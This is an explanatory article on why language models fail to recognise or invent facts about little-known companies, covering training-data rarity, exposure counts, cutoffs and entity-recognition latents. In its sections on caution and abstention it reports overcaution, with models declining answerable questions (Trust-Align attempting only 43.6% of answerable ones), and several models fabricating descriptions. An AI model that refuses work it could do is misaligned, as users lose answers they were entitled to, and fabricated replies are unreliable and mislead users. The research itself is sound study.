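# Why Language Models Fail to Recognise Lesser-Known Companies, Products and People

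## What a model can say about a name it hardly knows

Large language models are programs that generate text, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can usually describe a famous company at length. When asked about a small one, they may reply that they have no information, even though the company trades and has a website. They may also describe, fluently and in detail, a business that never existed.

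Suppose someone asks a chatbot, with web search switched off, what Brennock Dosing makes. Brennock Dosing is an invented name for a real firm of a dozen people that builds metering pumps for small dairies. Its public traces are a website, a trade directory entry and a few lines in a local newspaper. The chatbot's reply depends on what the model learned from those few pages, and on what later training taught it to do when it has little information.

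### Where an answer comes from

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. At each step, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. No one labels the statements in that text as true or false. As OpenAI explains in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, whereas a pet's birthday can't be worked out from anything else about the pet. Much of what there is to know about Brennock Dosing, such as its town, its owner and the year it opened, is similarly unpredictable. Its product is a partial exception, because the word "Dosing" narrows the possibilities, and a model may guess sensibly from the name alone.

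An exposure is one occurrence of a name or fact in the training text. A few names occur constantly, while very many occur only a handful of times. These rare names make up the long tail, and Brennock Dosing is rare even among them. A firm that opened after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, has no exposures.

A model retains what it learned from its exposures to a name in its weights. A card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, explains under the heading "ChatGPT is not a database" that the model doesn't store the texts it was trained on and can't look up answers. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone. Web search is a separate step outside the model that fetches pages and adds their text to the question. The answer in those pages may differ from the one the model would produce from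 its weights.

A model trained only to predict the next word continues documents. Given a question about Brennock Dosing, it might well add more questions, as on a quiz sheet. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on pairs of instructions and suitable replies, then adjusting it using ratings of its output. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which assembled more than 8,600 labelled refusals from public post-training datasets, reports that models learn to refuse at this stage. The reply "I have no information about Brennock Dosing" is therefore as much a product of training as a correct description would be.

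An entity is a particular named thing, such as a company, product, person, place or work. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test built from more than 60,000 non-existent names and terms, separates entities from terms like "nuclear chemistry", which stand for a general concept. An entity's name is supposed to refer to only one thing, but company names often don't, and this causes one of the errors below.

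### Six replies to one question

| Reply | Example for Brennock Dosing |
|---|---|
| Correct identification: a true description of the right entity | "Brennock Dosing builds metering pumps for small dairies." |
| Non-recognition reply: a statement that the model does not know of the entity | "I have no information about a company called Brennock Dosing." |
| Denial of existence: a statement that the entity does not exist | "There is no company called Brennock Dosing." |
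| Attribute abstention: declining to give one fact while treating the entity as known | "Brennock Dosing is a small engineering firm, but I can't tell you what it makes." |
| Fabricated identity: an invented description | "Brennock Dosing makes software that schedules medication in hospitals." |
| Namesake substitution: a description of another entity with the same or a similar name | "Brennock makes single-malt whisky." (True, let us suppose, of a distillery.) |

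The answers in the second and third rows make very different claims, though people often treat them as the same. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this difference with questions about the video game *Minecraft*, whose makers keep adding items. One question asked how many armor points "copper horse armor" provides. The answer is four, but the game's wiki documented the item only from July 2025, and the wiki pages available to the models stopped at 31 March of that year. Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed. Qwen3 32B, running in thinking mode, where the model writes out intermediate reasoning first, said that the game had no such item, put its protection at zero, and gave the figure for golden horse armor. Llama 3.3 70B, working without any pages, answered eight.

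Thakur and his co-authors accept only the Gemma reply. They mark a denial as a failure even when it is correct, because the model had no grounds for it. The same reasoning applies to companies, perhaps more strongly. Most firms of a dozen people are rarely mentioned in any text collection, so the absence of Brennock Dosing from a model's weights is hardly evidence that the firm doesn't exist.

Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. It includes the non-recognition reply and attribute abstention, but not denial of existence, which is an assertion. Researchers do not always make these distinctions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models about random entities from Wikidata, a public database that includes businesses, people and paintings, and sorted the replies into aligned, hallucinated and abstained. The abstained group includes refusals and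 deflections as well as admissions of not recognising the entity, and the hallucinated group does not separate fabricated identities from confusion with a namesake. To reduce confusion with namesakes, the benchmark adds a short label to each name, such as a person's dates or the entity's type. A user can do the same by writing "Brennock Dosing, the company".

Attribute abstention, in which a model declines to give one fact about a thing but presumes the thing exists, should be treated separately because it tends to signal familiarity. Jung and Gonen classified abstentions by kind and found that this kind made up a larger share of abstentions for common names and terms than for rare or non-existent ones. For example, a model that declines to say when a well-known festival began has still recognised the festival.

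Real replies also mix the types. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 35.9% went on to make specific claims about related matters. Nearly half of those contained something false or non-existent. So a chatbot may say it knows nothing about Brennock Dosing and then recommend a rival pump maker that does not exist.

### Refusals on safety grounds

If the user asks instead for the home address of the firm's owner, a model that replies "I can't help with that" is declining for a different reason. Giving the address could harm someone, whether or not it is in the model's weights. Von Recum and his co-authors distinguish what a model cannot do from what it should not do, and they place missing knowledge in the first category and privacy in the second. They also acknowledge that a single request can fall under both.

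Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety resemble each other in the model's internal activity as well as in their wording. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of prompts. In one, for example, a request for a phone number named either a fictional target or a real and sensitive one, and each version was paired with a near-identical prompt that the model could properly answer. They measured how the internal activity of six modestly sized models shifted between the answerable prompt and the one that called for refusal. The shifts for missing knowledge and for safety pointed in broadly the same direction, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. But a classifier trained to detect knowledge refusals scored only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, little better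 than chance, so the two remain partly distinct inside the model. The differences emerge mainly in its later layers.

A developer can also instruct a model to say that it doesn't know something. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the standing instructions for one version of its chatbot, tells the model to say it doesn't know about topics such as message limits and to direct users to a support page. These instructions are separate from the rules on harmful requests. When the model says "I don't know" because it was instructed to, the answer doesn't show what information its weights contain.

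### Four causes of the same sentence

A user who reads "I have no information about Brennock Dosing" cannot tell from that reply why the model gave it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), places the loss of rare knowledge at several stages, from initial training through post-training to generating the answer. The reply has four possible causes: the weights hold nothing about the firm, they hold something that the question fails to bring out, post-training has made the model too ready to decline, or a search found nothing.

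They differ in what should happen when the user rephrases the question ("Which products does Brennock Dosing sell?") or adds a detail ("the family firm in Cumbria that supplies dairies"). If the detail gives away the answer, the test is worthless. Asking several times also helps, because chatbots usually generate text with some randomness and a changed reply may be due to chance.

**Nothing stored.** If the weights hold nothing about the firm, rephrasing the question should not produce a true answer except by luck, and adding a detail should yield only what follows from that detail. A model told that the firm supplies dairies can infer that it makes dairy equipment, which looks like memory. A better check is to ask for a fact that the detail does not imply, such as the year the firm was founded. Von Recum and his co-authors distinguish missing information that postdates the training text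 from information that existed in time but was never included. A newer model might have the first kind and still lack the second.

**Stored but not recalled.** A model's weights can hold a fact that the question, as worded, does not retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered questions about it without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but with thinking turned off they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

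Rewording did not bring the facts back; across 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and his co-authors found no significant effect of phrasing. The original context did, by the definition of the test. Thinking also helped, recovering 40 to 65% of the stored facts that models built for thinking had missed, but at most a fifth of the facts that were not stored. If this is the cause, changing a word or two to a synonym should change little, while adding a detail of the kind that appeared near the firm's name in the training text may bring out further true facts. *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) proposes a formal version of the same test, in which the model must already know the added detail and the detail must not contain the answer.

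Two things limit how far this applies to Brennock Dosing. First, Wikipedia facts are more prominent than anything about a small pump maker, so we should expect models to have stored a much smaller share of the facts about Brennock. Second, the scoring excluded the rare replies in which the model made no attempt to answer, so the failures in this study were mostly wrong answers. They show that a model can fail to recall facts it has stored, which *Before the Word* (2026) also reports in its review of studies of models' internal states, but not how often the model then says it does not recognise the name. A model can also register a name as familiar and still be unable to give a single fact about it.

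A model can be too cautious, declining to answer even when it may be able to recall the fact. Models that know about the same amount differ a good deal in how readily they decline. Robertson and colleagues found that two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described the right entity in 38.8% of cases. When they failed to, Llama often abstained, while Gemma almost always made something up. Training can also make a model decline too readily. Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers had tuned to abstain, acknowledged its ignorance on 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

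If caution is the cause, the results should depend heavily on how a question is asked, especially on whether it offers a way to avoid answering. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on logic problems with the options true and false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it about a third of the time, and chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" almost as often when it took the same place. With the third option removed again, they got about 66% of the problems they had avoided right. Guessing would yield 50%, so if the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't find the answer, they could solve about a third of these problems. The extra option had little effect on multiple-choice tests of science and medicine, which are closer to questions about companies. Excess caution is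 therefore a real cause, but the size of its effect on factual questions remains uncertain.

For Brennock Dosing, the prediction is that "give me your best guess" will draw out a correct answer with no added detail. But the same pressure also draws out fabrications. Jung and Gonen's six main models treated non-existent things as real in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists. If a reply changes from "no information" to a confident description, that doesn't show the model knows the firm until someone checks the description. Asking the same model about a made-up but plausible name, an invented-name control, shows how readily it will describe a firm that doesn't exist.

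A chatbot that can search the web or a set of documents may fail to recognise a name because its search found nothing, and its reply may then reflect the search results more than its weights. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often abstained on their invented names, probably because the search returned no matches. The Gemma reply about copper horse armor is another example. Rephrasing should help only if it changes the search query. Adding the town, the full legal name or a corrected spelling may turn up the firm's website, and the reply should then change at once from nothing to a full description, including facts the chatbot could not have produced from its weights. However, more searching can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked about *Minecraft*'s Sulfur Cube, which was missing from its documents, GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly abstained, but after more retrieval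 it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

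## Rarity in the training data and how many mentions a fact needs

How well a chatbot can answer questions about Brennock Dosing without search depends first on how often the firm appeared in its training text.

In a ranking of every entity in a large body of text by number of mentions, the counts fall steeply and then trail off into the long tail. A common approximation, Zipf's law, makes the number of mentions proportional to 1/rank. If the top entity has 10 million mentions, the 1,000th has 10,000 and the 1,000,000th has 10. In a list of a million entities that follows this rule, the first thousand account for 52% of all mentions.

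The true slope may be steeper. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, ranked 65,026 scholarly concepts from OpenAlex, a database of research publications. Frequency was inversely proportional to rank raised to the power 1.23. At that slope, the 1,000th entity would have about 4,900 times as many mentions as the 1,000,000th. If the top entity still had 10 million mentions, the 1,000th would have about 2,000 and the 1,000,000th fewer than one. The slope also varied, from about 1 for broad fields to 3 or 4 for niche topics. Companies may follow a different slope, but a firm of a dozen people will be far down the list whatever the slope is.

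### Measures of rarity

Researchers can seldom count how often a fact appears in a model's training text, because most developers keep that text private. They use substitute measures, none of which works well for small firms.

Wikipedia page views are easy to collect and track recall fairly well. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models 1,400 questions graded by obscurity. For the 78 questions with page-view data, views had a correlation of 0.77 (where 1 is perfect) with how often models answered correctly. The number of Wikipedia language editions covering an entity had a weaker correlation, 0.50 over 557 questions. But page views don't measure how often a particular fact appears in the training text. People may read a town's page for its transport links or football club, while its founding date appears only in one paragraph of history. Li found that models knew the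 founding years of places about 31 percentage points less often than the places' prominence predicted. For academic journals, which appear often in bibliographies, they did 20 points better than predicted. Brennock Dosing has no Wikipedia article, so page views can't distinguish it from an invented firm.

Search engines cover more names. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) compared Google hit counts for exact phrases with counts in BookCorpus, a real training corpus, and found that the two rankings correlated at only 0.58. Counting exact phrases also makes long descriptions look like rare things. The rarest group in the study includes "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", and the most common includes "the film".

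Infini-gram, a search index for very large corpora, counts exact matches in the text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses it to count phrases in Dolma, an open web corpus, as a stand-in for training text that outsiders can't search. The paper lists inflated counts from common English words as a weakness. Exact matching can count too many mentions or too few. A search for "Brennock" also counts the whisky distillery, while a search for "Brennock Dosing" misses "Brennock's pumps", "the Cumbrian pump maker" and every misspelling. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on the English Wikipedia, where "Buffalo" may mean a city or its football team. As they retrieved more passages for each entity, the share that string matching got right fell as low as 27%. Their method, which uses context to identify the entity each mention refers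 to, stayed above 97%.

This way of working out which entity a name refers to is called entity linking. It handles shared names and many spelling variants, but it needs a catalogue of entities to link to. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used a program that links names to entries in Wikidata or DBpedia, a similar public database. A firm missing from both gets a count of zero, or its mentions are added to a namesake's count.

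All these measures can miss text in other languages. Kandpal and colleagues counted only the English part of the corpus behind BLOOM, a multilingual model, so a Slovenian manufacturer with hundreds of mentions in Slovenian could look very rare. Those mentions still matter, because *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that more frequent facts are more likely to be recalled in each language it examines. But a model may learn less from each mention in a small language because, as Badhe and colleagues point out, tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) break words from these languages into many fragments.

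Shared names make mentions harder to count, and they also make people harder for models to recognise. Li asked about 345 computer scientists and found that models recognised those with common East Asian names 22.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for those with unusual names and similar citation counts. Companies with common names, such as Summit Solutions, probably have the same problem.

### Counting documents and testing the cause

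In the founding study of rarity and recall, Kandpal and colleagues counted, for each quiz question, the training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Identifying the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. They checked 300 of the matched documents by hand. A third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of 100 documents therefore includes, on average, about 33 that give the answer.

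Accuracy rose in all the models with the number of relevant documents in the training data. The largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters (weights), correctly answered 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

Mentions of the entity alone were a poor guide to accuracy on rare facts. When the question and answer entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about either one no longer correlated with accuracy. A model can train on a thousand pages that name a company and not learn when it was founded unless some of them give the year. Li reached the same conclusion by comparing prominent and obscure entities. For prominent entities, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Fame increases mentions of the name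 much more than mentions of the year.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rarely mentioned facts are also harder for people. Human annotators, who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, were most accurate on questions about the rarest facts. Confusing wording is therefore an unlikely explanation for models' errors on these questions, although finding an answer on a page is a different task from remembering it.

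They also tested causation by retraining. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, an English web corpus. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model could hardly answer those either.

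The experiment is good evidence that documents cause recall of facts with plentiful coverage. It is much weaker evidence for rare facts, where the first model's accuracy was already low. Some of the drop occurred because the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

### The forecast about scale, and how it has fared

Kandpal and colleagues argue that adding more text of the same kind would not help much. They compared five corpora collected by different groups using different methods, and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A company mentioned twice in one web crawl is therefore unlikely to be well covered in another.

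On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives a different figure of 10<sup>15</sup>, which is about 5,700 times as many.

The general pattern has held up well. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li found that each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. In a comparison of 100 models released from September 2023 to June 2026, release date made no detectable difference at a given size. Small models became much better at reasoning over that period, but not measurably better at storing obscure facts.

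The extrapolated sizes are more doubtful, because recall seems to follow an S-shaped curve. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For the 16 models they used in the main analysis, the following formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

quality = σ(α log<sub>10</sub> P + β log<sub>10</sub> S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is the logistic function, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Size and frequency add together inside the function, so a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. In the Llama family, a model ten times as large scored about 0.22 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten times as many published works raised the score by about 0.08 across all four families. (S is only a rough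 proxy for exposures, since more papers on a topic also means more different papers to remember.)

Li's results have a similar shape. A tenfold increase in size adds 30 points on moderately obscure questions but only 2 on the hardest. A straight line drawn through the flat early part of such a curve will overestimate the size a model needs. GPT-5.5, which Li estimates to hold as much knowledge as an open model of roughly 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters, answered 67% of questions in the second-hardest of seven tiers. The original forecast used different questions, so this result can't refute it, but it makes 10<sup>18</sup> parameters look much too high.

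Even so, the best models correctly answered only 22 to 28% of the questions in the hardest tier. These low scores are partly a result of the design, because Li assigned questions to tiers by which of six reference models could answer them. Li also scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so cautious models may know more than their scores indicate.

One of Li's examples shows how far the limit has moved. Hackergame is a computer-security contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year. The models had changed, but more people had probably also written about the contest by then.

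### Exposures and storage

Real corpora are poorly suited to measuring how many times a model must see a fact to learn it, because nobody controls what else they contain. Several groups have therefore trained models on invented facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They measured in bits how much the models learned. One bit is enough to distinguish between two equally likely options, and a founding year with about 500 possible values takes about 9 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 when every fact appeared 100 times.

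The experiment measured how much a model can hold in total when it has more facts to learn than room for them. It took 1,000 exposures to fill the models up, which people sometimes misread as the number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than everything in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Each imaginary person took about 48 bits, apart from the name, so the model would have room for nearly 300 million of them. The models in the experiment had between 1 million and half a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, lack of space is probably not the main reason why a big model has no information about Brennock Dosing.

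The more likely reason is that a few exposures change the model too little. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and added passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, either word for word or as paraphrases. After each exposure, the probability that the model gave to the correct words jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. The next exposure added to whatever gain remained.

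Forgetting slowed over time, with the model losing about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but more training beforehand did not increase the gain.

Chang and colleagues hypothesise from this that there is a "learnability threshold". If the gap between two mentions of a fact is so long that the model loses everything it gained from the first, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. Five mentions of Brennock Dosing in a training run of ten trillion tokens would be two trillion tokens apart on average. Chang and colleagues extrapolated the threshold from fitted lines and did not observe it directly, but it would explain why running the same training for longer does little to help models learn rarely mentioned facts.

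Later studies measured how many exposures are needed, though for different kinds of learning. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of 20,000 imaginary people into ordinary web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. They tested whether a very small model could complete a sentence about a person. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models repeat passages word for word. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a more general kind of learning, in which a single simple operation inside the model leads from any company to its chief executive, for example, or from any country to its largest city.

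| Study | Parameters | What the model had to learn | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | 40 million | One attribute of an imaginary person | Rarely learned at 8 or fewer; recall climbs from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 |
| *Positional Fragility in LLMs* | 1, 3 and 8 billion | A passage, word for word | About 64, 32 and 16 |
| Merullo and colleagues | 1, 6 and 7 billion | One operation that works for a whole type of fact | About 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 on average for each pair of entities |

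The last row doesn't show how many mentions a single fact needs, since a model can recall one company's chief executive without having a general operation for recalling chief executives. The first two rows are more relevant to a small firm, and they suggest tens of exposures for small models and fewer for large ones. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* extrapolates to two or three exposures for a model with 70 billion parameters, though continuing the trend in its own figures gives closer to four. By either estimate, some small firms would be mentioned often enough, but repeating a passage word for word is different from answering a question about it, and the extrapolation goes well beyond the models in the experiment.

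Rare items may also need fewer exposures than common ones. In the 12-layer models tested in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. But if mentions fall as 1/rank, that sequence appears a tenth as often, so the model still takes about twice as long to memorise it. The effect stops beyond a certain rank, and it stops sooner in smaller models.

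Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn facts better from text that names the entity than from text that refers to it indirectly. A model therefore learns less about Brennock Dosing from a newspaper story that names it once and then calls it "the firm" six times than from one that uses the name all seven times. The training method also matters. Lu and Zhang compared standard training with a method that uses 4-bit numbers to reduce computation. On web text, the 4-bit method needed about 1.5 times as many exposures for the same recall, although the usual measure of overall prediction error differed by only 2%. Two models with almost the same overall error can therefore differ in whether they can recall facts about a particular firm.

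### What filtering and deduplication remove

These exposure counts cover only text that a model trained on, and a small firm's pages may not be included, because developers discard many of the web pages they collect. Some rules select pages by source. OpenWebText, one of the corpora in the study by Kandpal and colleagues, contains only pages that someone linked to on Reddit, which would exclude most pump makers. Other rules filter pages by the quality of their text. Brennock Dosing's home page might consist of a slogan, a phone number and a list of part numbers, and a filter that looks for well-formed prose could easily reject it.

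Filtering out useless text can help models learn rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text. With 100 exposures for each useful fact, the models stored a twentieth as much about the people as they had without the useless text. Even 1,000 exposures did not fully make up the difference. So filtering helps a model learn more from each remaining mention of a small firm, but it may also delete the only mentions there are.

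Deduplication removes repeated text, so if ten trade directories carry the same entry for Brennock Dosing, the entry may appear in the training data once instead of ten times. Programs that look for near-copies can drop a firm's entry completely. If a directory gives every firm an identical page with only the name and address changed, the program may keep one page and drop the others, and the page it keeps will probably belong to some other firm. These risks follow from how the tools work, but how many small firms disappear from training data altogether is uncertain.

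Losing exact copies probably harms recall less than you would expect from the number lost. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, word-for-word repetition produced a bigger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the model forgot repeated text faster in seven of nine comparisons, and the two ended up at a similar level. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when a fact always appears in the same wording, a model may memorise the sentence but be almost unable to use the fact to answer a question. Ten different descriptions of what Brennock Dosing makes would help a model far more than ten copies of its directory entry.

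### New products and the training cutoff

A new product can be rare in the training text even if it later becomes famous. Badhe and colleagues call facts that emerge after the training cutoff the "New Tail". They report that models tend to give outdated information about these facts or fail to recognise the change.

Coverage also gets thinner in the months before the cutoff. People write about a product for years after its launch, in reviews, comparisons, repair forums and second-hand listings. If the training text ends six months after the launch, it contains only the earliest of this writing, and crawlers will not yet have found some of the newest pages. Li's results are consistent with such a lag. Models correctly answered 26% of questions about entities founded since 2000, compared with 40% for those founded between 1900 and 1950. Li attributes this to younger entities having had less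 time to be written about, though the two groups may differ in other ways too.

The relevant date is when a page was written, not when the model was trained on it. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so a page from the final month can come up early in training and one from 2009 at the end.

A model's effective cutoff is the date up to which it is well informed about a given subject. This can be much earlier than the single cutoff date that developers often report, and that users naturally assume applies to everything. A few recent pages are enough to justify the reported date, and old copies of a page may outnumber the latest version. The effective cutoff can also differ between subjects. Journalists write about elections every day, whereas a directory of dairy suppliers may change once a year.

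Suppose a mid-sized toolmaker launches a cordless drill, the Ostrel 3, on 1 January. The table compares a model whose reported cutoff is 30 June, six months after the launch, with one whose cutoff is two years after the launch. The drill and the figures are invented, and the figures assume that the web gains 20 pages about the drill every month.

| | Cutoff 6 months after launch | Cutoff 24 months after launch |
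|---|---|---|
| Pages that mention the drill | 120 | 480 |
| Pages collected, if crawlers miss the last two months | 80 | 440 |
| Pages left, if filters keep one in four | 20 | 110 |
| Pages left after deduplication, if half were copies of one press release | 11 | 56 |
| Pages that give the drill's weight, if four in eleven do | 4 | about 20 |

The small models that Lu and Zhang trained rarely learned a fact at around four exposures, and their recall was climbing at around 20. A larger model might learn the weight from four. If it doesn't, it may still recognise the name, which has 11 exposures, and decline to give the weight. It may instead give the weight of the Ostrel 2, an older drill with years of reviews. A user who checks the launch date against the reported cutoff would see no reason to doubt that answer.

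## Recognising a name and recalling facts about it

Recognition means that the model internally registers a name, such as that of the Ostrel 3 drill, as familiar. Recall means that it retrieves a particular fact about the thing named, such as the drill's weight. Either can happen without the other, so there are four cases to distinguish.

| Case | Example | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, fact recalled | Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked which sport Michael Jordan plays | "Basketball" |
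| Unfamiliar name, nothing recalled | The same model, asked which sport Michael Batkin plays | An apology that it can find no definitive record of him |
| Familiar name, but not the fact asked for | The same model, asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper that Karpathy did not write |
| Fact stored but not retrieved | Gemma 2 9B, asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus | Usually "BMW" |

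The last two cases can't be told apart from the model's answers. In both, the model treats the name as familiar, then gives a wrong answer or declines that one question. Only a test of what is stored in the weights can distinguish them, and researchers disagree about how to run one.

### A signal for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for recognition inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are rough, since a model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name. They also depend on recall, so an entity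 counts as unknown if the model holds facts about it but cannot retrieve them.

The next step was to find something inside the model that tracks the labels. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. The numbers are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

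x ≈ a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub> + … + b

Here x is the model's list of numbers, each d is a pattern of the same length, each a is the strength of that pattern, and b is a fixed offset. Training penalises the autoencoder for any difference between x and the sum, and for every a that isn't zero. Because it can use only a few patterns at a time, many of them come to match something a person can name, such as a topic or a sentiment. Researchers call the patterns latents.

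Ferrando and colleagues read the model's activity at the last token of each name, when the model has first processed the whole name. For every latent they computed a separation score: the share of unknown entities on which the latent was active minus the share of known ones (or the reverse, for latents that respond to known entities). A latent active on 70% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. To find latents that work for any type of entity, they took each latent's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. Scores rose through the early layers of the 2-billion-parameter model, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

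The best unknown-entity latent responds to "20 Angry Men", to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". In an appendix, Ferrando and colleagues test both latents on other types of name, including companies, and take the results as a sign that the latents are general. But the companies are well-known ones such as Walmart, Sony and L'Oréal, and the unfamiliar names come from invented fantasy settings, so the test includes no small real companies.

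Two checks tested whether the latents track familiarity. The first examined whether they respond to improbable text instead, since unfamiliar names consist of improbable sequences of tokens. On ordinary web text, the latents' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable each token was (0.07 at most). The second check used 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-entity latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown-entity latent was active more often, as expected, but it was inactive on 24% to 47% of songs that should not have been in the training data. Some titles may have appeared there anyway, as older songs or everyday phrases. The latent could fail to flag a new product with an ordinary name for the same reason.

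### Steering the reply

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents affect what a model says by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's pattern to the model's activity as it runs. The model declined almost every question when they added the unknown-entity pattern. Adding the known-entity pattern made it decline slightly less often than usual, and it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. The model declined far less often when the researchers changed its weights so that no part of it could produce the unknown-entity pattern. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and the known-entity pattern did not reduce refusals in Llama.

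The autoencoders learned their patterns from the base model, before post-training. The familiarity signal therefore existed before the model learned to decline to answer, and post-training may have put the signal to a new use.

In one example, the effect of steering depended on its strength. Gemma 2 2B does not recognise the basketball player Leo Barnhorst, but when asked for his birthplace without steering, it answered Berlin. When the researchers turned up a single pattern to a strength of 200, the model replied that it had no access to such details, and at 400 that it couldn't find any information about a player of that name. At 800, it began describing a footballer with a similar name, Leo Barnhart.

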